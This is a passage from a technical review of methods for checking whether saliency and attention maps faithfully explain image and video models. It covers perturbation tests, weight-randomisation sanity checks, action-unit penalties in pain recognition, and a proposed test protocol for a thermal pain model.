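Neither procedure is reliable enough to use alone. Blurring a saliency map cannot add information about the model, but when Song and colleagues blurred maps before testing them, the blurred maps did better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. An attention map enlarged from a coarse grid is already blurred, so its score could be inflated for the same reason. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion often rank the same methods differently. It also describes a deliberately wrong map that beat leading methods on existing measures.

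These tests also work on body signals. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR with random controls to recordings of brain activity. For skin conductance, though, filling the removed segments with a flat line would be a poor choice, because a painless clip also produces a flat trace.

### Randomising the model

The tests so far change the image, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model. They replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map after each step. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. They also trained models on shuffled labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from models trained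 on the real labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even after all the weights were randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the map had completely changed which pixels counted for the class and which against it. The outline of a bird was still visible, though, so someone who looked only at the outline would have thought the explanation was intact.

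PainFormer's published maps would fail the shuffled-label test because the encoder was not trained on pain labels. Randomising the weights from the output backwards would start with the Embedding-Mixer and leave the maps unchanged until it reached the encoder.

Passing a randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing one. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of random noise get excellent scores, because two unrelated noise patterns are dissimilar. A faithful map can also fail, because skip connections carry information past a randomised layer. The model's outputs can then stay similar, and the map should too. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly when they randomised the model but clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*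 (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed for the purpose.

Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and Why*, combined randomisation with a covering test on videos of faces. Their language model also accepts video and reports emotions, actions and features of appearance such as black hair. For each answer, they calculated how important every frame was and chose a peak frame. They then used a form of attention rollout to map where the model's vision encoder attended in that frame.

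Kataria and colleagues randomised the layers of the language model and compared the new curve of importance over time with the original. The rank correlation fell from 1.0 (the original curve compared with itself) to −0.12 for emotions, −0.13 for actions and −0.22 for appearance. They conclude that the explanations come from what the model has learned.

That conclusion is reasonable for the choice of moment, subject to Binder and colleagues' warning about noise, but it doesn't extend to the map of the face. The vision encoder processes the frame before the language model does, so randomising the language model can't change the encoder's attention to that frame. The map of the face therefore needs its own test, as with PainFormer.

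Their necessity test partly shows whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction. They blurred the 10% of the peak frame with the highest attention and checked whether the model's answer changed, then did the same with random regions of equal area. Blurring the highlighted regions had 1.44 to 1.93 times the effect of blurring the random ones. Blurring the whole peak frame had 1.28 to 1.76 times the effect of blurring a random frame.

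The ratios are encouraging, but they don't show how often the answer changed. A ratio of 1.5 could mean 60% against 40%, or 3% against 2%. The random regions could also fall on the background, while the most-attended patch landed on the face about 1.4 times as often as chance. Part of the effect may therefore only reflect that the face matters more than the background. Random regions within the face would have been a stricter control, and a pain model would need them because its images usually contain little besides the face.

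### A model with a known answer

The tests above check a map without comparing it to a known correct answer. A correct answer is known when researchers label every frame with a PSPI score above zero as painful, because that label depends by definition only on the six action units in the PSPI formula.

Huynh and colleagues used this fact in their study of the UNBC-McMaster videos. As explained earlier, their network calculates its pain output from a list of numbers, one for each action unit, so they could remove a unit by setting its number to zero. The training used two penalties, where y is the pain output, y₋ₖ is the output with unit k set to zero, and γ is the smallest acceptable drop:

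Sensitivity penalty = average over PSPI units of max(0, γ − (y − y₋ₖ))

Invariance penalty = average over all other units of (y − y₋ₖ)²

Suppose γ is 1 and the pain output is 2.0. Removing the lowered brow, which is in the formula, reduces the output by 0.6 to 1.4, so the penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Removing the pulled lip corners, which are not in the formula, reduces the output by 0.3 to 1.7, so the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Training lowers both penalties by making the output depend more on the brow and less on the lip corners.

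Sensitivity and invariance are measured on patients left out of training. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which removing a PSPI unit lowered the pain output, and invariance is the share in which removing any other unit left it almost unchanged. Agreement is the overlap between the units the model invoked and the six in the PSPI formula.

| Training | Agreement | Sensitivity | Invariance | AUC |
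|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalties | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Invariance weight 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Invariance weight 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Invariance weight 8 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Huynh and colleagues chose the version in the last row. The second row shows why both scores are necessary. That version had the highest agreement, but it had become so reactive that removing an irrelevant unit changed its output in about two thirds of cases. Someone who tested only the PSPI units would have picked it as the most faithful. The researchers had no separate patients for choosing the weight, so the figures in the last row may be slightly optimistic.

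A control experiment on emotions supports their caveat that the test measures how closely a model follows the structure they supplied. They shuffled the list of which action units belong to which emotion and trained a model on the wrong list. Its agreement was 0.71 with the wrong list and 0.44 with the right one, because the penalties make a model follow whatever structure it is given.

They also asked a language model to name the action units behind each emotion. When they removed a unit from the calculation, the freely written explanation stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. A pain model that produces written explanations would need the same kind of test as one that produces heat maps.

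The main limitation for thermal images is that Huynh and colleagues changed the action unit values, not the image. Their test begins after the network has estimated how strongly the brow is lowered. If that estimate depended partly on the lighting of the forehead, setting it to zero would still lower the pain output, and the model would pass. Catching this requires editing the image itself, which they leave to future work.

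### A protocol for a thermal pain model

The five tests below would separate the effects of expression and skin brightness on a thermal pain model, even where both occur in the same part of the image. They need recordings from a real thermal camera with a fixed temperature scale, because synthetic frames can't show whether skin temperature matters. They also need a model that performs clearly better than chance at recognising pain in people it wasn't trained on. The maps should come from a method that uses the pain score, such as gradient-weighted relevance, so that they cover the whole system and not just the encoder.

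**One test compares pain and no pain in the same person.** Researchers average the maps of each person's painful clips, subtract the average for the painless clips, and add up the difference in regions they chose beforehand. If the highlighting increases during pain, clips in which only the expression or only the skin temperature changed can help explain why. An increase when the eyelids tighten without any warming points to expression, while an increase when the skin warms on a still face points to temperature.

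PainFormer's encoder has not been trained on pain, so it can serve as the control in the map comparison proposed earlier for ordinary face video. Researchers would also need a copy of the encoder trained on pain with all its weights free to change.

Researchers could make the skin warmer without changing the expression by adding 11 brightness steps to every skin pixel, then measure the change in the pain score. On a scale from 22°C to 38°C with 255 steps, this is about the 0.7°C rise that Erel and Özkan measured. Researchers should test both a constant increase throughout the clip, which imitates a person who is always warm, and a gradual increase, which imitates warming during pain. Adding the same amount to the wall as well would imitate a camera that reads too high.

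PainFormer might respond weakly to an even temperature shift across the whole image, because Gkikas and colleagues varied image brightness and contrast during the encoder's earlier training. This would have tended to make it less sensitive to such changes. Researchers should therefore also warm only the areas that the published map highlighted, around the eyes and beside the mouth.

Researchers can use editing software to tighten the eyelids or lower the brow of a resting face, then restore each region's original average brightness. They should also run clips through the same software without editing the expression, because any change in the pain score for those clips comes from the software.

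Combining the last two tests gives four versions of each clip. With invented pain scores, the results might look like this:

| | Normal skin | Skin 0.7°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Resting face | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pain expression | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The expression raises the score by 0.50 on normal skin and 0.53 on warm skin, an average of 0.515. Warmth raises it by 0.05 without the expression and 0.08 with it, an average of 0.065. This model's score would depend mainly on expression, even if its attention map followed the bright areas perfectly.

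The earlier tests can show that a model responds to warmth, but not whether the warmth is a pain cue or a shortcut, because a model would respond to added brightness in either case. To separate the two, researchers should use another camera to record new people in a cool room and a warm room, including some who are warm from exercise and not in pain. If accuracy falls, the new camera might be the cause, so researchers should also film some people with both cameras at once. Any difference between the two pain scores must then come from the cameras, since the person and the pain are the same.

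| Test | Favours expression | Favours temperature as a pain cue | Favours temperature as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and no pain, same person | Highlighting grows with muscle movement | Highlighting grows as the skin warms during pain | Highlighting follows brightness that is unrelated to the stimulus |
| Encoder with and without pain training | Pain training adds weight where muscles move | Pain training adds weight where skin warms during pain | Pain training adds weight to bright areas that don't warm during pain |
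| Warmer skin, same expression | Pain score hardly changes | Pain score changes | Pain score changes |
| New expression, same brightness | Pain score changes | Pain score hardly changes | Pain score hardly changes |
| New room and camera | Accuracy holds, and expression still drives the score | Accuracy holds, and warming during pain still raises the score | Accuracy falls, and the score follows the room, the camera or exercise |

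A real model could easily use both properties, and then the sizes of the two effects would matter more than which column fits best. Fear or surprise could also warm the face in every room, so a result that favours a pain cue would still need to be checked with the trials described earlier that use loud noises and false warnings.

Researchers could run the brightness and expression tests on PainFormer's synthetic frames without recording new data. A large effect of brightness would support Gkikas's view that the bright areas drive the model, but it would not be evidence that those areas were warm.
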